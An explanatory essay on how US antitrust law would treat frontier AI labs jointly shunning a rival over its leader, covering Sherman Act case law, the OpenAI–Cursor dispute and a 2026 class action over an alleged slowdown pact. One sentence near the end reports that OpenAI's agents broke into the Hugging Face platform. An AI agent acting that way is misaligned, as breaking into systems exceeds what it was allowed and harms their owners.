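# Antitrust limits on AI companies jointly shunning a rival lab because of who leads it

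## What would it mean for AI labs to shun a rival's leader, and why does antitrust law apply?

A group boycott, also called a concerted refusal to deal, is an agreement among firms not to deal with someone, or to press others not to. Firms have commonly used boycotts to raise prices or to keep a newcomer out of a market. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, might also agree to shut out a rival because they think the person who controls it cannot be trusted with the technology. In the United States, such an agreement falls under antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, and the labs' worry about the leader does not by itself exempt it.

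### An invented case

Suppose that five labs sell nearly all frontier models. Labs A, B, C and D together hold 80% of sales, Lab E holds 15%, and small firms hold the other 5%. E's founder, X, controls 55% of its votes, enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote alone. The leaders of A to D have no objection to E's prices or engineers, but they believe X is dangerous and are considering whether to shun E until X gives up control. X is hypothetical, and the legal problem arises whether or not they are right about X.

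They might do any of five things:

1. keep E out of the industry body through which they exchange safety and security information;
2. stop sharing threat information with E;
3. stop selling E access to their own models;
4. press cloud providers, chip makers and investors to drop E;
5. declare publicly that X is unfit to run a frontier lab.

One such industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lets several large AI developers share safety and security information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any startup. The article gives no reason for SpaceXAI's absence, which alone is not evidence that anyone kept the company out.

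Losing threat information would hurt E less visibly. One threat is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Evidence of a distillation campaign is scattered across many companies, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes that labs can compare without sharing the text) as useful to pool. If A to D pooled these and left E out, E would probably detect attacks later. A boycott meant to make AI safer could thus make E the easiest lab to copy from, and the damage might extend beyond E. Just Security notes, in discussing limited releases, that where several labs have comparable models, access to any one of them could be enough for a copier.

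A refusal to sell model access is an ordinary commercial refusal, and E could probably manage without one lab's models as long as three other labs would still sell. Pressure on suppliers would do E much more harm, because E cannot train or run models without computing power. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024) notes that AI depends on cloud platforms and high-powered chips, markets that were already concentrated. If the few large suppliers gave in to the pressure, E might have nowhere else to buy. A public declaration takes nothing from E directly, but some lenders and customers who read it would shun E without A to D having to ask.

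All of this affects E, not only X. E's staff, customers and other shareholders would bear much of the harm, though none of them can outvote X. A to D would stand to gain. If E closed and its customers moved to the remaining firms in proportion to present sales, A to D's share of the market would rise from 80% to about 94% (80 of the remaining 85 points). Because of that potential gain, a judge would look hard at the four labs' reasons even if they were sincere.

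### Why labs might want to do it

Althaus and Baumann (2020) set out the underlying fear in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. By malevolence they mean very high levels of at least some of the Dark Tetrad traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Starting from twentieth-century dictators, they argue that people with these traits often rise to power and may be overrepresented among business leaders too. They then consider what such a person might do with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Someone prone to taking risks might ignore warning signs during development, someone who readily makes threats might let a conflict escalate, and someone who controlled a sufficiently powerful system might even make their rule permanent. If they are right, a lab's safety depends on who owns it as well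 as on how well it tests its models.

Althaus and Baumann call the link between malevolent leaders and the broad risks they list "fairly weak", and they describe their AI scenarios as speculative. The larger difficulty for A to D is detecting malevolence. Most existing measures are interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can fool by lying, and the most dangerous people are the most likely to escape notice. Any imperfect test will also label some harmless people malevolent, and governments might misuse one against political opponents. Althaus and Baumann want research toward tests that resist manipulation, so that those who choose chief executives and heads of government could screen candidates, somewhat as officials do for security clearances. A to D have no such test, and they would be judging a competitor rather than a candidate for a post they are filling.

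The United States appears to have no general law under which an official checks the character of whoever founds or takes over an AI company. Merger review comes closest in form, but the Clayton Act of 1914, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) summarizes it, bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and that test does not consider the buyer's temperament. Labs that distrust X therefore have no licensing office to complain to, and they may be tempted to vet leaders themselves.

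### What the antitrust statutes forbid

The central U.S. statute is the *Sherman Act* of 1890. Section 1 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, and its wording isn't limited to agreements about price. If A to D agree to stop dealing with E, they have made a horizontal agreement, meaning an agreement between competitors, that restrains the trade each would otherwise have done with E. The Act's definition of "person" includes corporations and associations, so an industry body can be a defendant alongside its members. Read literally, section 1 would outlaw many ordinary contracts, since even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense. The Supreme Court long ago limited it to unreasonable restraints.

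Section 1 requires an agreement, so a lab that acts alone has a good deal of freedom. The FTC explains in its guide for businesses that any company may decide by itself not to do business with another, but that an agreement among competitors not to deal with a target may be an illegal boycott, especially if the group has market power. Market power is the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing so much business that doing so is unprofitable. The FTC also counts boycotts that disadvantage an existing competitor as illegal. E is an existing competitor and A to D hold 80% of sales, so the example is close to what the FTC warns against. The guide is a plain-language summary, however, and courts apply more complicated tests to boycotts.

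Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolizing, attempting to monopolize, and conspiring with others to monopolize. A single firm can violate it without agreeing with anyone, so the freedom to act alone has limits. A to D could probably still act alone as long as their shares are roughly equal, since each would then have about 20% of sales, far from a monopoly. The conspiracy offense might apply if the four meant to take the market for themselves, but section 1 better fits their declared aim, which is X's departure.

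Courts judge restraints under section 1 in two main ways. The per se rule makes some agreements illegal without proof of their effects. The FTC's examples are price fixing, dividing up markets and rigging bids, for which courts allow no defense or justification. The reasoning is that such conduct is almost always harmful, so a trial about its effects would add little. If the rule applied to A to D, they could prove that frontier models had become cheaper and better during the boycott and still lose. Whether the rule covers a boycott depends on the boycott's features.

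The rule of reason, the fuller test, weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. E would try to show, for instance, that its exclusion had raised prices or slowed the improvement of models. A to D would answer with a procompetitive justification, a reason for the agreement based on better products, lower cost or more competition. But their actual concern, that X might do something terrible, is not a claim about price, quality or competition. Even under the rule of reason, public-safety justifications for restraints "do not fare well", according to Just Security. The writers there have a stake in the matter. They developed a legislative proposal through a group called the Law Reform Institute, which supports a bill, introduced on July 23, 2026, that would protect some security collaboration among AI companies. The case for a bill looks stronger the stricter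 existing law appears, so their remark needs checking against the court decisions.

### Who could bring a case

Several kinds of plaintiff could act against A to D. The Justice Department can sue to stop violations of the Sherman Act, and only it can bring criminal charges under the Act. The FTC can bring a complaint before an administrative law judge, which may end in an order to stop the conduct, or in some circumstances go straight to federal court. It enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act rather than the Sherman Act, but the Supreme Court has held that every violation of the Sherman Act also violates the FTC Act. State attorneys general may sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or on behalf of the state as a purchaser, and most states have their own antitrust laws.

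Private parties can also sue. They bring most antitrust cases, and E would be the obvious plaintiff here. Private plaintiffs must have standing, meaning they are close enough to the harm to sue, and E, as the target, is well placed to show that. It could ask a court to order the labs to end the boycott, which may help a company losing its cloud contracts more than damages paid years later. A decision by both federal agencies not to act against the labs would not bind E or any state.

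### What it could cost

The criminal penalties are severe on paper. A corporation can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both. According to the FTC, the maximum fine can rise to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss if either of those amounts is over $100 million. If the boycott cost E $2 billion, for example, the maximum fine would be $4 billion.

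Prosecution is still unlikely here. According to *Antitrust Statutes*, an archived chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, every violation of the Sherman Act is technically a felony, but the department reserves criminal charges for "naked" or per se unlawful restraints among competitors, such as price fixing and bid rigging. An openly announced boycott over a founder's character is not much like those. Prosecutors could conceivably take a different view of a secret pact, particularly if the labs' messages focused on E's customers.

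Civil damages are the more realistic danger. The U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), the codified form of section 4 of the Clayton Act, lets anyone whose business or property an antitrust violation has injured recover three times the damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. E would win $6 billion for its $2 billion loss, plus those costs. The court may add simple interest, only on the actual $2 billion, for some or all of the time between the start of the suit and the judgment. Congress tripled damages deliberately. In a submission on private enforcement, the U.S. Department of Justice explained that plaintiffs need an adequate incentive to take on costly litigation, and it quoted the Supreme Court's description of them as "private attorneys general".

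Liability is also joint and several, so E may collect the full judgment from any one defendant, according to the *Report and Recommendations* of the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created to review the antitrust laws. Suppose E pursues D, which joined late and did the least. D owes the full $6 billion and cannot make A, B and C pay their $1.5 billion shares. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981) that antitrust defendants have no right to such payments, known as contribution. In that case, a buyer of ready-mix concrete had sued one producer over an alleged price-fixing conspiracy, and the producer wanted three others to share any damages. The Court reasoned that Congress had not provided a right to contribution and, by allowing treble damages, had shown that it meant to punish wrongdoers rather than reduce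 their liability. Opponents of contribution had argued that the risk of bearing the whole judgment would discourage firms from joining a conspiracy.

Settlements increase the risk for a lab that doesn't settle. Courts treble the damages before subtracting what other defendants have paid in settlements, according to the Antitrust Modernization Commission. If A, B and C each settled for $500 million, D would face $6 billion minus $1.5 billion, or $4.5 billion, which is more than twice E's loss. Subtracting the settlements before trebling would leave D owing $1.5 billion. Each lab therefore has a strong reason to settle early, which gives E leverage even with a case it might lose at trial.

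A firm can limit its exposure by confessing to the Justice Department and winning leniency. If it then cooperates satisfactorily with the civil plaintiffs, it may owe only actual damages and escape joint liability for the whole conspiracy, according to *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (Chambers, 2025), a guide for lawyers. Firms receive leniency for reporting a crime, so it would help a lab only if prosecutors regarded the boycott as criminal.

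Fear of this liability already affects cooperation that excludes no one. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, which Brookings cites, the Supreme Court warned that the threat of criminal punishment could deter businesses from useful conduct near the legal borderline. Comparing notes on suspicious accounts is conduct of that kind, but it is much harder to say the same of an agreement by firms with 80% of sales to cut off a competitor until its founder steps down.

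## When do separate refusals to deal count as an agreement?

If Labs A to D wanted E gone, they would probably not sign a contract about it. Each might announce, within a few weeks of the others, that it had decided alone to stop dealing with E. If all four were telling the truth, E would have no claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. E's case would therefore depend on showing how the four competitors came to make the same choice.

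### A firm's freedom to choose its partners

The right to refuse alone goes back to *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate told its dealers what prices to charge and stopped selling to those that charged less. Prosecutors indicted the company under the Sherman Act. The trial judge read the indictment as not alleging any agreement between Colgate and the dealers, so he dismissed it, and the Supreme Court affirmed. The Court wrote that a private business with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly may decide for itself whom to deal with, and may "announce in advance the circumstances under which he will refuse to sell". Lab A could rely on that language if it published and followed a policy of not selling model access to any lab whose founder holds voting control.

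A company can lose this freedom by enlisting others to enforce its policy. In *United States v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1960), a drug maker got its wholesalers to cut off retailers who sold below its suggested prices. The Supreme Court found an unlawful combination because the company had gone beyond announcing a policy and refusing to sell, and had enlisted others to enforce it. Lab A would take a similar step if it persuaded a cloud provider to drop E. A and the cloud provider would then have an agreement, even if B, C and D knew nothing about it, and E could ask a court to decide whether that agreement was reasonable.

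Section 2 of the Sherman Act sets a different limit, which matters only to firms with monopoly power or a good chance of getting it. In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. The two had sold a joint pass for years. The larger company then offered Highlands a smaller, fixed share of the revenue, and ended the pass when Highlands refused. It also refused to sell Highlands lift tickets at full retail price to bundle into a pass of its own. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20% to 11%, and a jury awarded it $2.5 million before trebling. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The larger company had given up ticket sales and skiers' goodwill to weaken a smaller rival, and had not persuaded the jury that it had a normal business reason.

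The Court has since kept that ruling narrow. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a phone company had, according to regulators, failed to give rivals the network access that a 1996 statute required. A customer of one of those rivals sued under section 2 and lost. Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its refusal did not suggest, as the ski company's had, that it was sacrificing profit to hurt them. Scalia also gave reasons that apply well beyond the phone industry. He reasoned that firms that must share what they build have less reason to build it, that judges are badly placed to set the terms of sharing, and that rivals forced to negotiate may end up colluding.

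A is far from a monopoly, so a court would probably never have to choose between these two cases. The choice would matter if one lab became dominant. If that lab ended a long and profitable supply contract with a rival, refused to sell even at its list price, and could offer no business reason, it would look much more like the ski company than like Verizon.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A refusal in August 2026 came close to the case of a lab acting alone. Cursor is a tool that helps programmers write code with AI models from several labs. SpaceX, which Elon Musk leads and which owns SpaceXAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12 and said it would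 not provide future models to Cursor in the meantime.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, given its "experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It alleged that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI said Musk had admitted the xAI violation under oath earlier in the year. The admission concerned distillation. OpenAI also pointed out that its agreement with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

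Musk replied on X that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's two leaders untrustworthy. He has described using another lab's models to generate training data as an industry standard, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, a newsletter. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was more conciliatory. He wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, and that the two companies were talking to resolve the matter. Users could still reach OpenAI's models in some other ways, including through their own OpenAI accounts and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure.

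The other labs did not follow. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that his company would "continue to increase compute to support Claude models in Cursor", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. This makes an agreement hard to infer, because a competitor that was party to one would be unlikely to offer Cursor more capacity. A section 2 claim would not be much easier. OpenAI ended a voluntary relationship of nearly four years, and the ski company in *Aspen Skiing* also ended a voluntary relationship. But OpenAI supplied only 5% of Cursor's traffic and gave a contractual reason for leaving, which makes the facts very different.

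OpenAI's reason was also narrower than the one A to D have in mind. It complained of broken contracts, which a court can check, and did not claim that Musk's character made him unfit to control AI. Section 1 does not require a firm acting alone to have a good reason, so OpenAI did not need one.

AI Central reports that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and two months later revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking. OpenAI said that testing rivals' models was standard practice. If refusals like these became common, an outsider could see a pattern in them, even though each lab would have its own obvious reason not to supply a competitor.

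### Telling an agreement from a coincidence

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest that an agreement was made. Parallel conduct alone is not enough, because firms facing the same market often reach the same decision separately. Customers of the large regional phone companies had alleged that the companies agreed to stay out of one another's territories. Their evidence was mainly that every company had stayed out. They also quoted the chief executive of one company, who had said that competing in a neighbor's territory might be a good way "to turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Court held that the case could not go forward despite the quotation, since the executive had also said in the same published interviews that entering such markets was a bad business model.

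A judge applies *Twombly* at the start of a case, usually before the plaintiff can demand the defendants' emails. If E knew only that four labs had stopped dealing with it, E might lose before it could look for the messages that would prove its case. Plaintiffs who get past this stage later face a harder test under *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984), which requires evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

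Lawyers call the extra evidence "plus factors". Courts look for messages or meetings between the rivals, for a motive to act together, and above all for conduct that would have made no sense for a firm acting alone. Suppose A stops selling E access to its models while B, C and D continue. A loses a customer, and E buys from someone else. A's refusal puts real pressure on E only if the others also refuse, so a court might ask why A would give up the revenue without some assurance from them.

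The labs' fear of X does little to justify a boycott, but it could help show that there was no agreement. A lab that sincerely believes X is dangerous has a reason to stop selling to E even if doing so loses it money and its rivals keep selling. For that argument to be convincing, the lab's past conduct would have to fit the belief. If B had worried about X for two years but kept selling to E until the week A stopped, E's lawyers would ask what had changed.

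### Invitations and go-betweens

Firms can also agree without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, which together controlled about three-quarters of the best feature films. He demanded that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing their major films for less than 25 cents in the evening, or as part of a double bill. Each letter named all eight distributors as recipients. In several Texas cities, the distributors then imposed much of what he had demanded. The government had no direct proof that they had discussed the demands with each other, but the Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy.

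The Court reasoned that every distributor could see that its rivals had received the same demand. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others, but all of them could gain if they complied together, and the new terms departed sharply from their earlier practice. It was enough that the distributors had gone along "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". A plaintiff in E's position could therefore try to show that A had openly asked its rivals to act together and that they had knowingly done so, without proving that B had made A a promise.

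In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court considered a more active go-between. Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States and worried about competition from cheap warehouse clubs such as Costco. It persuaded at least ten toy makers, one at a time, to stop selling the clubs the products it stocked. The toy makers were reluctant because the clubs were a growing outlet, and none wanted to give it up while its competitors stayed, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. A Mattel executive acknowledged that Mattel's decision depended on its competitors doing the same. The court upheld the FTC's finding that several of the toy makers had a horizontal agreement with one another, as well as separate agreements with the retailer.

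A cloud company could play that part in the example. Suppose A, B, C and D all rent computing power from the same provider, and A asks it to drop E. If the provider tells A that it will do so only if its other large customers support the decision, and then reports back that B, C and D have agreed, it has done what Toys "R" Us did. The labs would have a horizontal agreement even if they had never discussed E with each other. The roles could also be reversed, with A persuading three competing cloud providers to drop E by assuring each that the other two would.

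Companies that act through an industry body can still be making an agreement with one another. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a joint company that the league's 32 teams had set up to license their logos. In 2000 the teams authorized it to grant exclusive licenses, and it gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive license for hats. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its own license, sued. The league argued that it and the teams were a single entity when they licensed logos, and so could not conspire. The Court unanimously disagreed. The teams were separate businesses with separate interests that would otherwise have competed to license their logos, so section 1 applied to decisions they made through the joint company. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the exclusive license was illegal.

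If A to D voted through an association to cut E off, they would be in the teams' position, since they would still compete with one another for customers. The association would have to defend the decision itself, because showing that a single body had made it would not defeat E's claim.

A company that invites a rival to collude can face an FTC complaint even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006 the FTC settled a complaint against Valassis, one of only two U.S. producers of the coupon booklets that come with newspapers. On a 2004 conference call with stock analysts, its chief executive had described the terms on which Valassis would stop competing with its rival for customers. The rival did not accept, so there was no agreement for section 1 to forbid, and the FTC relied on its own statute's ban on unfair methods of competition. No court tested that theory because the case settled. But the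 case shows that enforcers may treat a public statement as a message to competitors even if it seems addressed to someone else.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Consumers have made a similar argument about the leaders of frontier labs. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down improvements to their models, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They seek triple damages and hope to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since September 12, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

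On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded in agreement the same day, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The filing contains only press reports and the executives' public statements, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes.

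The plaintiffs trace the coordination back further, to July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they cite a statement the leading labs signed, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This may be some of their best evidence, because the labs in effect admitted that slowing down alone would hurt a lab, which is the kind of plus factor courts look for.

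The plaintiffs' use of Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver is more doubtful. He had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government. Altman then said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request as proof that the companies saw their conduct as coordination, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. But a careful firm may ask for permission because it has not yet agreed to anything, and if courts generally took such requests as admissions, companies would have a reason not to ask. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they do not object to AI companies asking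 Congress or the White House for regulation. Lehane's remark could do the companies more damage, because it concerns actual contact between competitors.

None of the four companies immediately commented on the suit. OpenAI's Lehane had already said that the three labs needed no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had denied its request to separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

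The plaintiffs have stronger grounds for alleging an agreement than the customers in *Twombly* did, because the defendants' leaders were responding to one another's proposals. It is less clear what the companies allegedly promised, since agreeing that the industry should slow down does not commit a company to a particular pace. The companies can also point to independent reasons for slowing down. OpenAI, for example, had slowed work on its Astra model before Amodei's essay appeared, because of security concerns after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

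The plaintiffs in *Buist* allege that the four companies agreed to a slowdown, not a boycott. They accuse SpaceXAI of joining the agreement, though OpenAI had publicly expressed distrust of its owner three weeks earlier. Even a clear victory for the plaintiffs would therefore not establish when rivals may exclude a competitor. The case still shows the risk to A to D of arguing against X in public. Openness is no defense to a charge of conspiracy, and the plaintiffs here turned an essay and the replies to it into a complaint within six days. The injunction they want would forbid only joint limits, leaving each company free to slow down on its own for safety reasons.

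### Three versions of the example

Suppose first that A acts alone. It reviews E's conduct, decides that X is dangerous, and stops selling E access to its models when the contract allows. B, C and D keep selling. E has no section 1 claim, because A has agreed with nobody, and a section 2 claim would be very weak. E could sue for breach if A had promised to supply it for longer. A would keep its antitrust protection only if it made the decision without involving the others. If A called B to ask whether it was planning the same thing, E would have some evidence to use against A, even if B refused to answer.

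In the second version, A publishes its reasons and the others follow, and the result depends on what A writes and how they respond. Suppose A explains only its own decision, and B, C and D do their own reviews over the next six months. B stops selling to E, C demands stricter contract terms, and D demands them only after E breaks an agreement. This looks like independent judgment, even though all three had read A's post. Now suppose A writes that no lab can do this alone, and that it will cut E off on March 1 if the others will too. If all four then stop on March 1, the facts are close to *Interstate Circuit*, and E's complaint would probably survive a motion to dismiss.

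A harder case lies between these. A urges other labs to "consider their position" on E, and within a week B, C and D all announce that they will not deal with E until X gives up control. The shared condition is evidence of an agreement, because labs that were separately worried about X might have asked for different things, such as an independent board, outside safety audits or a limit on X's authority over releases. If they all chose the same remedy at nearly the same time, a judge could reasonably suspect that they had settled on it together.

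In the third version, the leaders of all four labs join a video call and decide to cut E off. If E can obtain a recording, notes or testimony from someone on the call, it no longer needs to rely on inference to prove an agreement. The agreement is complete when they make it, even if nobody has signed anything or refused to deal with E yet, although E could not collect damages until it had suffered some harm. Holding the call under the name of an industry association would not help them, for the reasons the Court gave in *American Needle*.

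D's chief executive might say nothing on the call, and D might then stop selling to E the following month. Silence would be a poor defense, since D had heard the plan and then carried out its part. If D had second thoughts, it would do better to tell the others clearly that it was leaving and then keep dealing with E. In *United States Gypsum*, the Supreme Court accepted that a firm can withdraw from a conspiracy by acting against its aims and making that known to the other members. If D did not withdraw, it could owe three times E's entire loss.

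## Is every joint refusal to deal with a rival illegal?

A joint refusal to deal with a rival is not always illegal. Even if E proves that A to D agreed to stop dealing with it, much depends on whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason. In 1959 the Supreme Court wrote as if the per se rule covered every group boycott, but its later decisions narrowed the rule. It probably still covers joint pressure on E's suppliers, but almost certainly not a joint refusal to write research papers with E.

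### How the Supreme Court narrowed its ban

In *Klor's, Inc. v. Broadway-Hale Stores, Inc.* (1959), a San Francisco appliance shop sued Broadway-Hale, a department-store chain with a branch next door. Klor's alleged that the chain had used its buying power to draw ten manufacturers and their distributors into a conspiracy to refuse to sell to Klor's, or to sell only on much worse terms. The defendants did not dispute this when they asked the trial judge to dismiss the case. They argued that shoppers had lost little because hundreds of other shops sold appliances, some within a few blocks. The judge agreed that the dispute was a "purely private quarrel" and dismissed the suit.

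The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. Justice Black wrote that group boycotts had long been in the forbidden category, even when they lowered prices for a time. It did not matter that the victim was "just one merchant" whose failure would barely affect the wider economy, because a monopoly can grow by eliminating small firms one at a time. On that reasoning, A to D would lose once E proved the agreement, even though customers still had four large labs to choose from.

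The Court narrowed the per se rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985). Northwest, a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers, charged members and nonmembers the same prices but paid its profits to members as rebates, so members in effect paid less. It expelled Pacific Stationery without explanation, notice or a hearing. Northwest later said that Pacific had failed to report a change in its controlling owner, while Pacific said it was expelled because it had a wholesale business. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless Northwest had market power or exclusive access to something essential to effective competition. Pacific had not tried to show either and had relied on the lack of a hearing, which the Court said could not decide the antitrust question.

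Justice Brennan's opinion also described what earlier per se cases had in common. The boycotters had often cut off a supply, facility or market that the victim needed to compete. They had often held a dominant position, and they had no plausible argument that their conduct made the market more efficient. He added that a boycott can be illegal per se without having all of these traits.

A year later the Court decided *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers had been asking for patients' x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The federation, a group of fewer than 100 dentists, forbade its members to send them. Its members included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. The Court acknowledged that the refusal resembled a group boycott, but it declined to apply the per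 se rule. It wrote that the rule had generally been limited to firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

The dentists lost anyway, under a shortened rule of reason that lawyers call a "quick look". They had agreed to withhold a service their customers wanted, and the Court saw no offsetting benefit to competition. The FTC had also found that, for years, insurers in the two areas could not get the x-rays. The dentists objected that the FTC had never defined a market or proved their power in it. The Court answered that proof of market power is only a substitute for proof of harm, so a plaintiff who can show the harm itself may not need to prove market power.

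The last of the four cases, *NYNEX Corp. v. Discon, Inc.* (1998), is the most useful to a defendant. Discon removed obsolete telephone equipment for New York Telephone. It alleged that the phone company's purchasing affiliate switched to a more expensive competitor, AT&T Technologies, which secretly returned part of the money at the end of the year, and that telephone customers bore the cost through regulated rates. Discon said that it lost the work because it refused to join the fraud, and that it then went out of business. A unanimous Court held that the switch was not a per se illegal boycott, because the per se rule for boycotts requires a horizontal agreement among direct competitors and Discon had described one buyer choosing one seller over another. Discon therefore had to prove harm "to the competitive process", which its own collapse did not automatically show.

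Justice Breyer worried that a broader rule would let plaintiffs claim triple damages over business decisions that were improper for other reasons, such as nepotism or "personal pique". That phrase would not help A to D much, even though their quarrel is with a person, because Breyer was writing about a single buyer. He explained *Klor's* as a case in which the appliance suppliers had agreed with one another. A to D are direct competitors with 80% of sales, so their agreement is the horizontal kind that Discon could not show.

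It remains unclear which refusals by such a group are bad enough for per se treatment. The Court quoted a leading antitrust treatise's point that boycotts are per se illegal in name, but that judges routinely consider justifications when deciding which agreements belong in the category. A to D would therefore probably get to give their reasons early, even if E asked for the per se rule. The choice of rule would still matter a great deal. The law firm Holland & Knight, writing about proposals for labs to slow AI development together, calls the same choice "outcome-determinative".

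### The rule of reason, step by step

In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), a case about a card company's ban on merchants steering customers to cheaper cards, the Court applied a three-step framework. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. The defendant then offers a procompetitive justification. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less harmful means would have achieved the same benefit. Courts usually consider market definition and market power at the first step.

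A market consists of the products that customers treat as real alternatives to each other. Economists often test a proposed market by asking whether a single seller of everything in it could profitably raise prices by a small, lasting amount, such as 5%. If so many customers would switch to something else that the increase would be unprofitable, the proposed market is too narrow. A to D would say that many businesses are content with cheaper or older models and would switch to them. If adding those models doubled total sales, A to D's share would fall from 80% to 40% and E's from 15% to 7.5%. E would point to customers who pay extra for frontier models because nothing else can do their work. The 80% share in the example is correct only if the market is limited to frontier models, as E would argue.

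A combined share of 80% is strong evidence of market power if new firms can't easily enter. In Discon's trade, the Court thought almost anyone who could remove a switch and sell it for scrap might have entered. A new frontier lab, by contrast, needs a great deal of money and computing power. A to D could still argue that current shares in a young industry are a poor guide to next year's, especially if one of the small firms were growing quickly.

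E can show harm directly, by proving actual harm to competition, or indirectly, by proving market power along with some evidence of harm, according to SCOTUSblog's account of *American Express*. For direct proof, E would compare the market before and after the boycott, as Justice Brandeis told courts to do in a 1918 opinion quoted in a U.S. Department of Justice speech. That could be hard in AI, because if prices were already falling quickly, they might keep falling during an illegal boycott. E would need evidence that prices fell more slowly, or that better models arrived later, than they would have without the boycott. Under *NYNEX*, E's own lost sales would not be enough, but evidence that E had been the lab undercutting the others would help a great deal.

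A to D would then have to justify the agreement. Their fear of what X might do with powerful AI would be a weaker justification than reasons tied to a joint project, because courts have been hostile to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Holland & Knight describes the rule of reason as applying where a restraint accompanies a legitimate collaboration. If the four labs ran a shared system for detecting distillation and E had leaked the system's data, leaving E out would protect the system and encourage the others to contribute. An agreement to cut off E's cloud contracts would be only a restraint, with no joint project for it to support.

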